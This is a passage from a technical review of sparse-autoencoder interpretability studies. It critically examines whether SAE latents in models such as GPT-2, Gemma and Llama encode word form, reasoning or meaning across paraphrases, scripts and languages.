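| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |

If the two effects are additive, the word's share in GPT-2 falls from about 87% at the first layer to about 65% at the last. The decline is uneven. In LLaMA-2-13B, the ratio is 0.262 at layer 10 and 0.476 at layer 20, and in ELECTRA it rises from 0.250 at layer 6 to 0.542 at the last layer.

The values also depend on the choice of words and texts. With Wikipedia sentences for 20 ambiguous nouns, GPT-2's ratio fell only from 0.98 to 0.57. Pairs that shared only the word were again more similar than pairs that shared only the meaning at every layer of the three models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested this way.

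Part of the word's advantage may come from where they recorded the activations. GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA process text from left to right, so an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. In "The bank refused her a loan", the activation at "bank" depends only on "The bank", which doesn't show which sense applies. When the words that identify the sense come later, the two senses therefore look more alike at "bank" than they would at the end of the sentence. BERT and ELECTRA use the whole sentence at every position, and their ratios are still above zero, so missing context cannot be the only reason. Restricting the test to sentences where the identifying words come first, such as "The boat drifted towards the bank", would show how much missing context contributes.

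### The token-embedding baseline

The ratio for token embeddings is the baseline one would measure in a model that did not distinguish senses, because a token's embedding does not depend on context. "Bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about loans as in one about rivers, so changing its meaning has no effect on the similarity. The ratio is below 1 only because synonyms tend to have more similar embeddings than unrelated words do.

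Ait Hou and Hwa use this value as a control. They argue that if the ratio inside the model exceeds it, the influence of word form is not simply inherited from the input. They report that six left-to-right models pass, namely the four in the table plus Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B. But all six pass at layer 0, by margins of 0.015 to 0.096. BERT and ELECTRA fail even at that layer, and in all the models, every later layer for which they report a value is below the baseline. In LLaMA-2-13B, for example, the ratio is 0.406 by layer 5, about half the baseline of 0.815.

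By this criterion, the results show only slight amplification of word form beyond what the embeddings provide, and only at the first layer. They fit a simpler account, in which each word begins with a fixed vector and later layers gradually add information about its meaning in context. The main finding still holds, because word form can mislead someone who interprets a neuron or a latent even if its influence is inherited from the embeddings.

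### Latents that do not separate senses

Ait Hou and Hwa next looked at published SAEs for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. For each ambiguous word, they counted a latent as active if it responded in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of the two senses. They counted an active latent as sense-blind if it responded to both senses with similar strength, meaning a Cohen's d below 0.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the typical spread within each group.

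| Layer | Sense-blind share, 32,000 latents | Sense-blind share, 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In SAEs for Pythia-410M, the sense-blind share was 19 to 36%, so the overall range was 18 to 36%. The larger dictionary had a higher share than the smaller one at four of the five layers and a lower share at one. If these latents mixed senses because the dictionary was too small, the share should have fallen with the larger dictionary.

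GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right, so if the preceding words don't yet indicate a word's sense, no latent at that word's position can separate the senses, regardless of dictionary size.

Small samples also make the classification less reliable. With about ten sentences per sense, the estimate of d has a standard error of about 0.44. If activations are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the latents with no true difference between senses will have an estimated d above 0.5. About a quarter of those with a true d of 0.8, conventionally considered large, will have an estimate below 0.5 and may count as sense-blind. A true d of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, so a latent near that threshold still provides some information about the sense.

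### Sense-blind latents and word detectors

Ait Hou and Hwa interpret sense-blind latents as detectors of word form. But a latent can respond equally to both senses of "bank" without having anything to do with the word "bank". Consider three latents and their activations at the four words from the example:

| Latent for | bank (loans) | bank (rivers) | lender | sofa | Sense-blind for "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
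| the word "bank" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| any noun | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| financial institutions | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | no |

Comparing the two senses distinguishes the last latent from the others, but only the activations on other words distinguish the first from the second. A word detector should therefore have a low d, but other kinds of latent can have one too.

The study's main example looks more like the general latent than the word detector. Latent 5132, from the smaller SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2, is sense-blind for 232 of 407 words, including "foot", "church", "kick", "dance", "win" and "cell", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa reasonably reject its published automatic label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", because the latent is active far too often for that label. They conclude that it "encodes lexical form, not a coherent concept".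 But a latent that responds in much the same way to so many words does little to identify which word is present. It could track a part of speech, a position in the sentence or something common to most text.

One such latent, 5132, may account for about a fifth of the sense-blind total at layer 8 in the smaller SAE. An average word there has 2.7 sense-blind latents, which makes about 1,100 word-latent pairs over all 407 words. Latent 5132 accounts for 232 of those pairs if the study counted it by the same rules. The 18 to 36% therefore describes latents that do not separate senses, and the share that detects particular words could be much lower.

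Ait Hou and Hwa did test specificity for neurons. Without using sense information, they searched for neurons that respond consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% clearly separated the senses. The 67.3% means little without knowing what share of other neurons are sense-blind, since by the calculation above, about three quarters of neurons with no preference for either sense would have an estimated d below 0.5.

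The probe results were also mixed. Probes identified the word with about 85% accuracy whether they used sense-blind, sense-selective or randomly chosen neurons, so information about word identity is spread across the layer rather than concentrated in the sense-blind neurons. Probes identified the sense with 91.1% accuracy from the sense-selective neurons and 41.9% from the sense-blind ones, but part of this gap follows from how Ait Hou and Hwa selected the two groups. In their test on the 20 ambiguous nouns, accuracy was 89.8% from the sense-selective neurons and 83.6% from the sense-blind ones. Always guessing the more common sense may score well in that test, but the result also fits the idea that many weak preferences add up.

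Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to remove the influence of word form. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the mean activation for its synonyms from the mean for the word itself, then found the directions along which these differences varied most. Removing the first 20 directions from GPT-2's 3,072-dimensional neuron activations reduced the gap between same-word and same-meaning pairs from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. This suggests that a small part of the space contains much of the difference. How the gap closes is unclear, because the paper reports a rise of 0.019 for same-word pairs and a fall of 0.054 for same-meaning pairs, which would have widened it.

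When a latent matches a candidate direction, the study rightly recommends checking whether the texts that activate the latent most strongly share a word and, if so, whether the latent distinguishes that word's senses. The example of latent 5132 adds a third check, whether the latent is inactive on unrelated words.

### Alignment with token embeddings

Comparing a latent with token embeddings tests for lexical content more directly, because each embedding belongs to one known token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for single-token latents, which respond mainly to one word and its variants.

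They selected these latents from lists of the 20 tokens that activate each latent most strongly. The strongest activation, v₁, has to stand well above the second, v₂:

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁ ≥ 0.3.

One word and its variants must also fill at least 60% of the list, and the top token must be a complete word. One qualifying latent has the top token "commenting", followed by "commented", "comment" and "comments". In GPT-2 small, 364 of about 295,000 latents met all three criteria, 331 of them in layer 0.

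Cho and colleagues then computed the cosine between each latent's decoder direction and the embedding of its top token. The mean was 0.674 for single-token latents and 0.392 for the others, a large difference that is extremely unlikely to be due to sampling (p < 10⁻⁴²). At a cosine of 0.674, the embedding accounts for 45% of the decoder direction's squared length, compared with 15% at 0.392.

The result supports the claim that these latents have lexical content. Cho and colleagues chose latents because a single word dominates their activations, then found that these latents also point towards that word's embedding. The p-value applies to the difference between the two groups and would be just as low if none of the latents had anything to do with meaning.

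The location of the latents makes a lexical reading still more likely. Cho and colleagues describe layer 0 as encoding token identity before attention brings in information from other positions. A latent with access only to the token itself cannot distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money. In later layers, a latent might respond to "bank" only in texts about finance, and it would still count as a single-token latent because "bank" would fill its list of top tokens.

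Alignment with an embedding also does not determine what a latent does. Ablating single-token latents generally lowered the model's score for the corresponding token more than ablating comparable latents did. To test whether direction alone explained this, Cho and colleagues looked for other latents whose cosine with the token's embedding was within 0.02 of the single-token latent's. In five layers of Gemma-2-2B, they found 315 such controls for 590 single-token latents. Ablation changed the token's score by a median of −0.0032 for the single-token latents and practically zero for the controls. Few close controls exist, though, because latents that align this well with an embedding are usually single-token latents.

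Two latents for the same token can also differ in effect. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs trained by different methods each have a latent for "al", as in "et al.". Ablating one lowers the token's score by 0.38, while ablating the other lowers it by 2.72.

### Why another study found low cosines

In *VASAE*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report very different results for GPT-2 small. In the standard SAEs they trained, the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and the nearest token embedding was mostly around 0.1 to 0.2.

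The explanation for this must lie in the latents, the activations or the training, because the scoring method cannot account for it. Zhang and colleagues took the highest cosine with any of the 50,257 token embeddings, whereas Cho and colleagues used only the embedding of the top activating token. For a given latent, the first score is therefore at least as high as the second.

Zhang and colleagues counted every latent in the dictionary. Single-token latents make up 1.35% of the published GPT-2 dictionary at layer 0 and less than 0.1% at each later layer, so a similar minority would barely affect a distribution over all latents. But this does not explain why even the other latents in Cho and colleagues' study averaged 0.392.

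The SAEs also used different activations. Zhang and colleagues took activations after each layer adds its output, so even their first dictionary includes what the first layer computes. Cho and colleagues found a sharp change at the start of the network, where 86.8% of GPT-2's layer-0 latents had no close counterpart in layer 1. They do not say which model produced the means of 0.674 and 0.392. If it is GPT-2 small, nearly all its single-token latents come from layer 0, where activations are closest to the embeddings.

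Training may matter too. Zhang and colleagues gave their SAEs one latent for each of the 50,257 vocabulary items and trained them on at most 6.4 million tokens, which they could reuse up to 20 times. For that many embeddings in 768 dimensions, the calculation used for the LoRA adapters gives a median highest cosine of 0.15 by chance, which is in the middle of the reported range. The low values could mean that the latents represent something other than single tokens, or that many of them never moved far from their random starting directions.

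Zhang and colleagues' main experiment shows how much alignment depends on the training objective. They added a term to the training loss that favors latents close to their nearest token embedding. In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2, between 89 and 94% of latents then had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a token embedding. These SAEs explained 96.5% of the variance in the activations on average across the layers, the same as standard SAEs. The same activations can thus produce SAEs with almost no alignment or almost complete alignment, so a high cosine with a token embedding may reflect the SAE's training as much as the language model. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the name of the nearest token does not explain a latent.

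### Random labels for words

When a candidate direction comes from a probe, researchers can also estimate how much the probe gains by memorising words. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, did this for probes that predict a word's part of speech from SAE latents at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B.

Bondielli and colleagues use a control that gives each word a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. For example, every "bank" might become a pronoun and every "lender" an adverb. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only word by word. The probe reached an accuracy of 0.54 on the random labels and 0.88 on the real ones. They conclude that word identity plays a minor role.

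Another of their results contradicts this conclusion. A probe trained on the token embeddings, which don't depend on context, also reached an accuracy of 0.88. The word alone is therefore enough to match the accuracy of the probe on the SAE latents. A probe on the original layer-30 activations reached 0.92, so context may add a few points at that layer.

The random labels underestimate the role of words because they are assigned regardless of how similar the words are. Nouns tend to have embeddings similar to those of other nouns, so a probe that has learned some nouns can recognise others without using context. If "bank" is randomly labelled a pronoun and "lender" an adverb, their similarity no longer helps. The accuracy of 0.54 therefore measures what the probe gains from pure memorisation and excludes what it gains from similarities between words.

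The latents also showed signs of tracking word forms. For each part of speech, Bondielli and colleagues selected a small group of latents that covered at least 95% of its words in the training texts. Parts of speech with few members, such as determiners, needed fewer latents. The researchers note that a few latents for individual forms such as "the" would be enough to cover them, without a latent for the whole category. The latents selected for subordinating conjunctions were also active on prepositions, in part because English uses words such as "after" and "since" as both.

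The same control could test a match between a probe and an SAE. A researcher would randomly assign labels to words many times, train a probe on each assignment, and record the probe's highest cosine similarity with any direction in the SAE's dictionary. Every occurrence of a word keeps the same label, unlike in an ordinary permutation test, so the control probes can match latents for individual words. If the real probe's match is no closer than theirs, memorising words is enough to explain it.

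If it matches better, similarities between words could still be the reason. Testing the probe on ambiguous words can rule this out as the explanation for its accuracy. A probe that depends only on the word has to give "bank" the same label in every sentence, so its accuracy is exactly 50% on equal numbers of sentences about loans and rivers.

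## Features said to represent reasoning

Reasoning is a property of whole passages and, unlike a sense of "bank", isn't tied to a particular word. The same argument can be worded in many ways. Researchers therefore usually look for reasoning in an SAE by comparing two collections of text, which differ in vocabulary and style as well as in reasoning.

### Selecting latents by contrast

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Contrastive selection measures how active each latent is on chain-of-thought text and on other text, then picks the latents with the largest differences. Several studies have interpreted these latents as features of the reasoning process. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests that interpretation.

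A single word can produce the whole difference in activation between reasoning passages and others. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on "wait", which models often write before they correct themselves, and 0 on everything else. If "wait" occurs in 30% of the reasoning passages and 2% of the others, the latent's highest activation per passage averages 3 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The pooled standard deviation is 3.39, so Cohen's d is 2.8 / 3.39 = 0.83, a large effect. "Therefore" could produce the same result, and formatting may have produced a similar one for the latents near the evaluation-awareness probe.

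As with the two identical "bank" latents, agreement with another method would not expose the mistake if both methods used the same texts.

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning latent. It must be much more active on reasoning text than on other text, stay inactive on text that contains phrases typical of reasoning but no reasoning, and stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the argument.

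Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. The six models were four from the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, Llama-3.1-8B, and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. One reasoning dataset contains 1,000 difficult mathematics problems and the other 6,000 questions on varied subjects, both with the reasoning written out. The non-reasoning text came from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. In each of the 14 main configurations, they kept the 100 latents with the highest d. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04.

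The selection depended heavily on the dataset. In the two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 latents selected with the mathematics problems were also among the 100 selected with the general questions. A latent that represents reasoning in general should appear in both lists, although different questions may call for different kinds of reasoning.

### Injecting a few tokens

For each selected latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in reasoning text, then inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. Adding three tokens to a 64-token passage doesn't turn it into reasoning, so if the latent becomes more active, the tokens alone may be enough to activate it.

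Ma and colleagues inserted tokens in eight ways, such as putting three at the start, scattering them through the text or adding a frequent phrase. For each method, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They classified each latent by the method that gave the largest d. If the difference was statistically significant, they called the latent token-driven when d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven when it was at least 0.5 and weakly token-driven when it was at least 0.2. They called all other latents context-dependent.

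| Model | Configurations | Large effect (d of at least 0.8) | Any effect (d of at least 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 23 to 54% | 45 to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 39 to 66% | 72 to 90% |
| DeepSeek's Llama model | 2 | 25 to 46% | 59 to 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 26 to 37% | 67 to 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 6 to 8% | 43 to 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 1 to 2% | 43 to 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B, other ranking methods | 2 | 59 to 65% | 95 to 96% |

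The paper's headline result is that injecting a few tokens activates 45 to 90% of the candidates. That range covers only the 14 main configurations, in the first three rows, and includes small effects. If activations are roughly normally distributed, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen altered passage has a higher activation than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 56% of the time. Of the 1,400 latents in the main configurations, 44% showed a large effect, 30% showed a medium or small one, and 26% were context-dependent. Large effects were rare in the Gemma 2 models.

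Ma and colleagues also compared activation sizes for the mathematics problems at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. The mean was 417 on unaltered web text, 550 after the most effective injection and 558 on reasoning text, while the medians were 26, 69 and 144. Injection nearly matched reasoning text on the mean but reached less than half its median. A few very active latents may dominate the means, and more typical latents may be much less active after injection than on reasoning text.

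### Does the injection test favour words?

Classifying each latent by the strongest of eight methods makes a lexical classification more likely, because a latent counts as context-dependent only if all eight fail. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.063, so a latent with no true response would reach 0.2 by chance with at least one of the eight methods less than 1% of the time. But a latent with a true d of 0.1 would reach 0.2 about 37% of the time if the eight estimates were independent. The rule can therefore considerably increase the number of latents classed as weak, but it cannot explain most of the large effects.

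A bigger problem is that Ma and colleagues report no control in which they insert random words or words that activate a different latent. Any out-of-place insertion might raise a latent's highest activation in a passage. In the one configuration for which they compare the methods, putting tokens at the start worked best for 70% of the latents, so the tokens' position might matter as well as their identity.

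A latent can also respond both to a cue and to reasoning. Take backtracking, which means abandoning a step and trying another, and three hypothetical latents:

| Passage | Latent for "wait" | Latent for backtracking | Latent for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking, with "wait" | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Backtracking, without "wait" | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| "Wait", without backtracking | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

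Token injection compares only the last two rows, so it classifies the latent for both the same way as the latent for "wait". Separating them requires the second row, a paraphrase without the cue. Ma and colleagues tested paraphrases only on context-dependent latents, so they did not check whether the 45 to 90% of latents that responded to injected tokens also respond to reasoning expressed in other words. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out latents that combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning.

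### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to test the context-dependent latents. Gemini proposed what each latent detects, based on the latent's top tokens and the passages that activated it most. It then wrote five passages that fitted the proposal but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that had activated the latent strongly. A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if the latent's activation on it exceeded half of the latent's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three errors of each kind or after ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict on the latent.

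Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 latents in each main configuration, 248 in total. Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature and 236 as confounds with high confidence. None of the 126 latents from the other configurations was classified as genuine either.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One latent in Gemma 3 4B seems to track a style of narration. It was active on a passage in which the writer announces, in the first person, the steps for working out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of her seven, but inactive on a paraphrase that describes the same subtraction impersonally. It was also strongly active on "To support the developers effectively, I first comprehensively stocked the break room".

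Other cases depend on what counts as reasoning. One latent's false positives include "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately", which is a plan, so a latent for planning should respond to it. One of the same latent's false negatives appears to paraphrase a passage that multiplies 63 by 400 in steps, but it mentions only general shortcuts for multiplication. If it is a paraphrase of that passage, the rewording also removed some of the reasoning.

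The procedure is also strict. Three errors of each kind in 50 attempts are enough for a latent to fail, so one that handled 90% of both kinds of passage correctly would still have about a 79% chance of failing within ten rounds. However, Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents, and 75% of these searches ended within two. Fewer than 1% of latents with 90% accuracy would fail that quickly, so most of the latents they tested must have made such errors often.

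### Steering with the top latents

In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with the three latents that ranked highest for the mathematics problems. They added each latent's decoder direction, scaled to twice the latent's highest activation, and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions.

| Steering with | AIME | GPQA |
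|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Latent 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Latent 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Steering with two of the latents lowered GPQA accuracy by 24 and 18 percentage points, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. Both resulting accuracies are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering may have disrupted the model's output more generally, for example by preventing valid answers. Linking the decline to reasoning would require a comparison with equally strong steering on unrelated latents. The lack of improvement isn't evidence against a role in reasoning either, since a latent may be necessary for reasoning even if increasing its activation doesn't help. Ma and colleagues do not regard steering as a reliable test of whether a latent represents reasoning.

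### Why sparsity can keep a cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to learn cues. They model an activation on reasoning text as

activation = cv + b(g₁w₁ + … + gₙwₙ).

Here v is the direction of a cue that occurs in every reasoning passage, and c is the cue's strength. The n directions w₁ to wₙ represent everything that varies between reasoning passages, such as phrasing and the order of steps. All directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The numbers gᵢ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1/n, so the variable part has an average squared length of b² for any n.

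The SAE in this model already has a latent for every direction and could reconstruct the activation exactly. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the total activation. Because the directions are perpendicular, this splits into a separate problem for each one: if the activation's component along a direction is x, find the z that minimises

(x − z)² + λ|z|.

For a positive x, setting the derivative to zero gives z = x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. Negative values work the same way. The cue's strength therefore falls by only λ/2. Each of the other components has a typical size of b/√n, which shrinks as n grows. Once that size is well below λ/2, nearly all of these components become zero.

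The theorem turns this into a bound. With u = λ√n / (2b), the share of the variable part's energy, or squared length, that survives is on average at most

√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u.

For λ/b = 0.4, u is 0.2√n. The exact values in the table come from a formula in the proof, and the last column assumes a cue of strength c = b:

| Dimensions n | u | Bound on energy kept | Exact energy kept | Cue energy kept |
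|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 64% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% | 64% |

Ma and colleagues also prove a much looser bound for TopK SAEs. With ten active latents and 400 dimensions, it still allows 38% of the energy to survive.

They present the model as a motivation for their experiments and note that it does not describe how an SAE learns its directions. The model also does not specify whether v is a word, because v is whatever all reasoning passages have in common. If a language model had a constant direction for "working through a problem", sparsity would preserve that direction as well as it preserves the one for "wait".

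The result also depends on the theorem's assumption that every passage spreads its variable part thinly over all n directions. Suppose instead that each passage used only one of 400 directions, perhaps one for backtracking and another for splitting a problem into cases. With the same energy, that component would have size b, and the SAE would keep 0.8b, or 64% of the energy. Sparsity therefore removes reasoning only if each passage spreads it thinly over many directions.

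### Concepts that occur together

How far a cue displaces a concept should also depend on how often the two occur together. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled this frequency directly, though not for reasoning. They generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar that sets each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. This let them choose how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. For each level of correlation, they trained supervised probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

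To score an SAE, they looked for the latent whose activation correlated best with each concept's label on separate test sentences. The probes scored best, but most methods, including the probes, did worse once the correlation between the concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5. For two properties that each occur in half of all texts, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of texts have both or neither. Cue words and reasoning steps may well be that closely linked in chains of thought. One exception was the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between texts and did not deteriorate until the correlation was perfect.

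Replacing an SAE with a labelled probe can therefore separate reasoning from its cues only if the training texts include some that contain the cues but no reasoning, and some that contain reasoning but not the cues.

Mueller and colleagues also found that most latents tracked only one concept, but each concept involved many latents. A probe's predictions kept improving noticeably until it could use at least ten latents. Probes detected all four concepts reliably, so the information was present in the activations even though no single latent captured it fully. The failure of all 248 latents in the reasoning study likewise does not rule out a representation of reasoning spread across several latents, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. One could test this by training a classifier on a small group of latents and checking its output on paraphrases and counterexamples.

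A latent that tracks one concept can still influence others. When Mueller and colleagues steered with the latent that most affected a given concept, other concepts changed too. For standard SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the effect on the intended concept averaged about a quarter of the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. This ratio was the same for training correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, so correlation in the training data does not explain it. The study used simple sentences and only four concepts, so the figures may not hold for ordinary text.

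### Autoencoders for whole passages

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) responds to the finding about reasoning by changing the SAE. Its chunk-level SAEs average activations over 32 to 512 consecutive tokens and encode only the average. A direction present at one token in 128 keeps 1/128 of its strength in the average, while one present at every token keeps all of it. Averaging should therefore weaken the signal from isolated cue words, although a cue can also alter the activations of later tokens.

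They trained three types for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring passage, and Joint-Chunk does both. For comparison, they trained two token-level SAEs on the same text: an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, which is trained to give neighbouring tokens similar latent activations. All have 65,536 latents.

The test covered five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking and planning. Wang and colleagues define planning as organising actions towards a goal, a definition broad enough that it would include packing china. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 passages, and Wang and colleagues used 400 of them to choose one latent from each SAE. They then set each latent's detection threshold so that at most 5% of 208 unrelated documents exceeded it.

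For the other 100 passages, the language model wrote two new versions of each: a cue-free version that keeps the reasoning but removes the typical words, and a cue-only version that keeps those words but removes the reasoning. For backtracking, the Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the cue-free passages (95% confidence interval roughly 56 to 75%). Both token-level latents detected less than 5%, which is no more than the threshold allows for unrelated text.

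High recall is of little use if the latent also responds to cue-only passages. Wang and colleagues report that Mean-Chunk rejects such passages, but they plot the rates for individual SAEs without giving the numbers. They do give the average of cue-free recall and cue-only rejection over all five kinds of reasoning, which is 46.6% for BatchTopK, 25.9% for Temporal, and 59.2 to 64.0% for three versions of Joint-Chunk. A latent that never activates would score 50%, slightly better than BatchTopK, because it would miss every cue-free passage and reject every cue-only one. Temporal's average implies that it rejected at most 51.8% of the cue-only passages, and it would have reached that rate only if its cue-free recall was zero. Joint-Chunk did better, but it was still far from reliably separating reasoning from its cues.

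The test was also harder for the token-level SAEs. The cue-free passages leave out words that had activated the token-level latents, and the cue-only passages include such words. Wang and colleagues did not tailor the passages to the chunk-level latents in this way. They defend this choice by saying that they want to find reasoning that lacks the usual cues, but the choice makes the gap between 66% and 5% a poor measure of how much better chunk-level SAEs are in general.

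Part of the difference may also come from scoring. Wang and colleagues repeated the test after pooling the token-level activations over 128-token passages and resetting the thresholds. For backtracking, BatchTopK's cue-only rejection rose by 24 percentage points, while its recall on the original passages fell by 31. Pooling during scoring can therefore make a token-level latent less sensitive to cues without any change in training, but the latent then also misses more reasoning.

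A Mean-Chunk latent could still depend on a cue that runs through a whole passage, such as the tone of a story in which something goes wrong. To find such a cue, researchers would need to run a search like the one Ma and colleagues ran with Gemini, with counterexamples written for each chunk-level latent.

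## The same meaning in other words, scripts and languages

Paraphrasing showed that many supposed reasoning latents detect words or style, but a paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words. A translation into a language with a different alphabet replaces nearly all of them. A latent that is active on both an English sentence and its Russian translation can't be responding to one particular spelling. Such comparisons provide the strongest evidence that SAEs learn semantic latents.

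### Counting shared latents

The simplest comparison records which latents are active on each of two texts and ignores how strongly. The Jaccard index measures how far the two sets overlap:

overlap = latents active on both texts / latents active on at least one of them.

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two texts each activate 20 latents and share 10 of them, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. Here it compares two texts within one SAE, unlike co-activation similarity, which compares two latents over many texts.

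If every text activated 20 of 16,384 latents at random, two texts would share 0.02 latents on average, an overlap of practically zero. Unrelated sentences overlap far more than that, with averages from 0.13 to 0.49 in two studies that use Serbian. Some latents probably respond to things that most sentences have, such as a full stop at the end, and others to the language. The overlap between unrelated sentences in the same languages and scripts is therefore a suitable baseline.

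### One sentence in two scripts

Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other. For example, "banka" (a financial bank) becomes "банка". The words, grammar and meaning stay the same, but the language model receives different tokens for everything except digits and punctuation.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, assembled 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne tested five models from Google's Gemma 3 family, with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, using published SAEs with 65,536 latents at three or four layers per model. Karne recorded which latents were active at the last token of each sentence, because a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence only at that point.

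The table gives the average overlap with a Serbian sentence, combining both scripts and all layers:

| Parameters | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Paraphrase, other script | Unrelated sentence, other script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
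| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the active set less than paraphrasing does. The averages over all models, 0.58 and 0.54, support this, but the pattern holds only in the three largest models. In the smallest model, paraphrasing disturbs the set less.

A high overlap between scripts shows that the latents don't depend on particular tokens, but they may still depend on particular words. A model could learn which Cyrillic letters correspond to which Latin ones, so a latent could respond to the word "banka" in either script without representing its meaning.

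Paraphrases in the other script are more informative because they change the wording as well. Their overlap in active latents stays between 0.46 and 0.49 in all five models, and Karne suggests that two opposing trends cancel out. But the overlap for unrelated sentences halves as the models get larger. The margin over this baseline therefore grows from 0.07 to 0.26, which means that the active latents distinguish a reworded sentence from an unrelated one much better in larger models.

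### From English to a Russian paraphrase

Karne (2026) changed script, language and wording all at once in a larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. The study used 300 sentences from news reports, children's books and travel guides, which professional translators had put into Serbian and Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases. Native speakers checked the results and corrected 4% of the English paraphrases, 9% of the Russian ones and 29% of the Serbian ones.

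The main experiment covered every layer of Gemma 3 27B and used SAEs with 16,384 latents. The average overlaps were:

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
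| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. At layer 31, an average text activated about 22 latents, so an overlap of 0.39 means about 12 shared latents, and 0.13 means about 5. Texts that share a meaning therefore have about seven more latents in common than texts that don't.

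The pattern was similar in two smaller Gemma 3 models, in SAEs with 262,000 latents, and in Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs trained by a different method. But it depended on using only the last token. When Karne took each latent's maximum activation over all tokens, the overlap was close to 1 regardless of the texts, and when he averaged activations instead, the results varied erratically across layers. The finding therefore describes the latents active at the end of a sentence. A latent can be active there because of the whole sentence, even if it responds to single words elsewhere.

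Other research suggests that script can matter more. According to Karne, Verma and colleagues found in 2026 that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a largely different set of latents. Karne points out that such text is rare in training data, whereas both Serbian scripts are in everyday use. On this view, latents are independent of script only for scripts that appear often enough in the training data.

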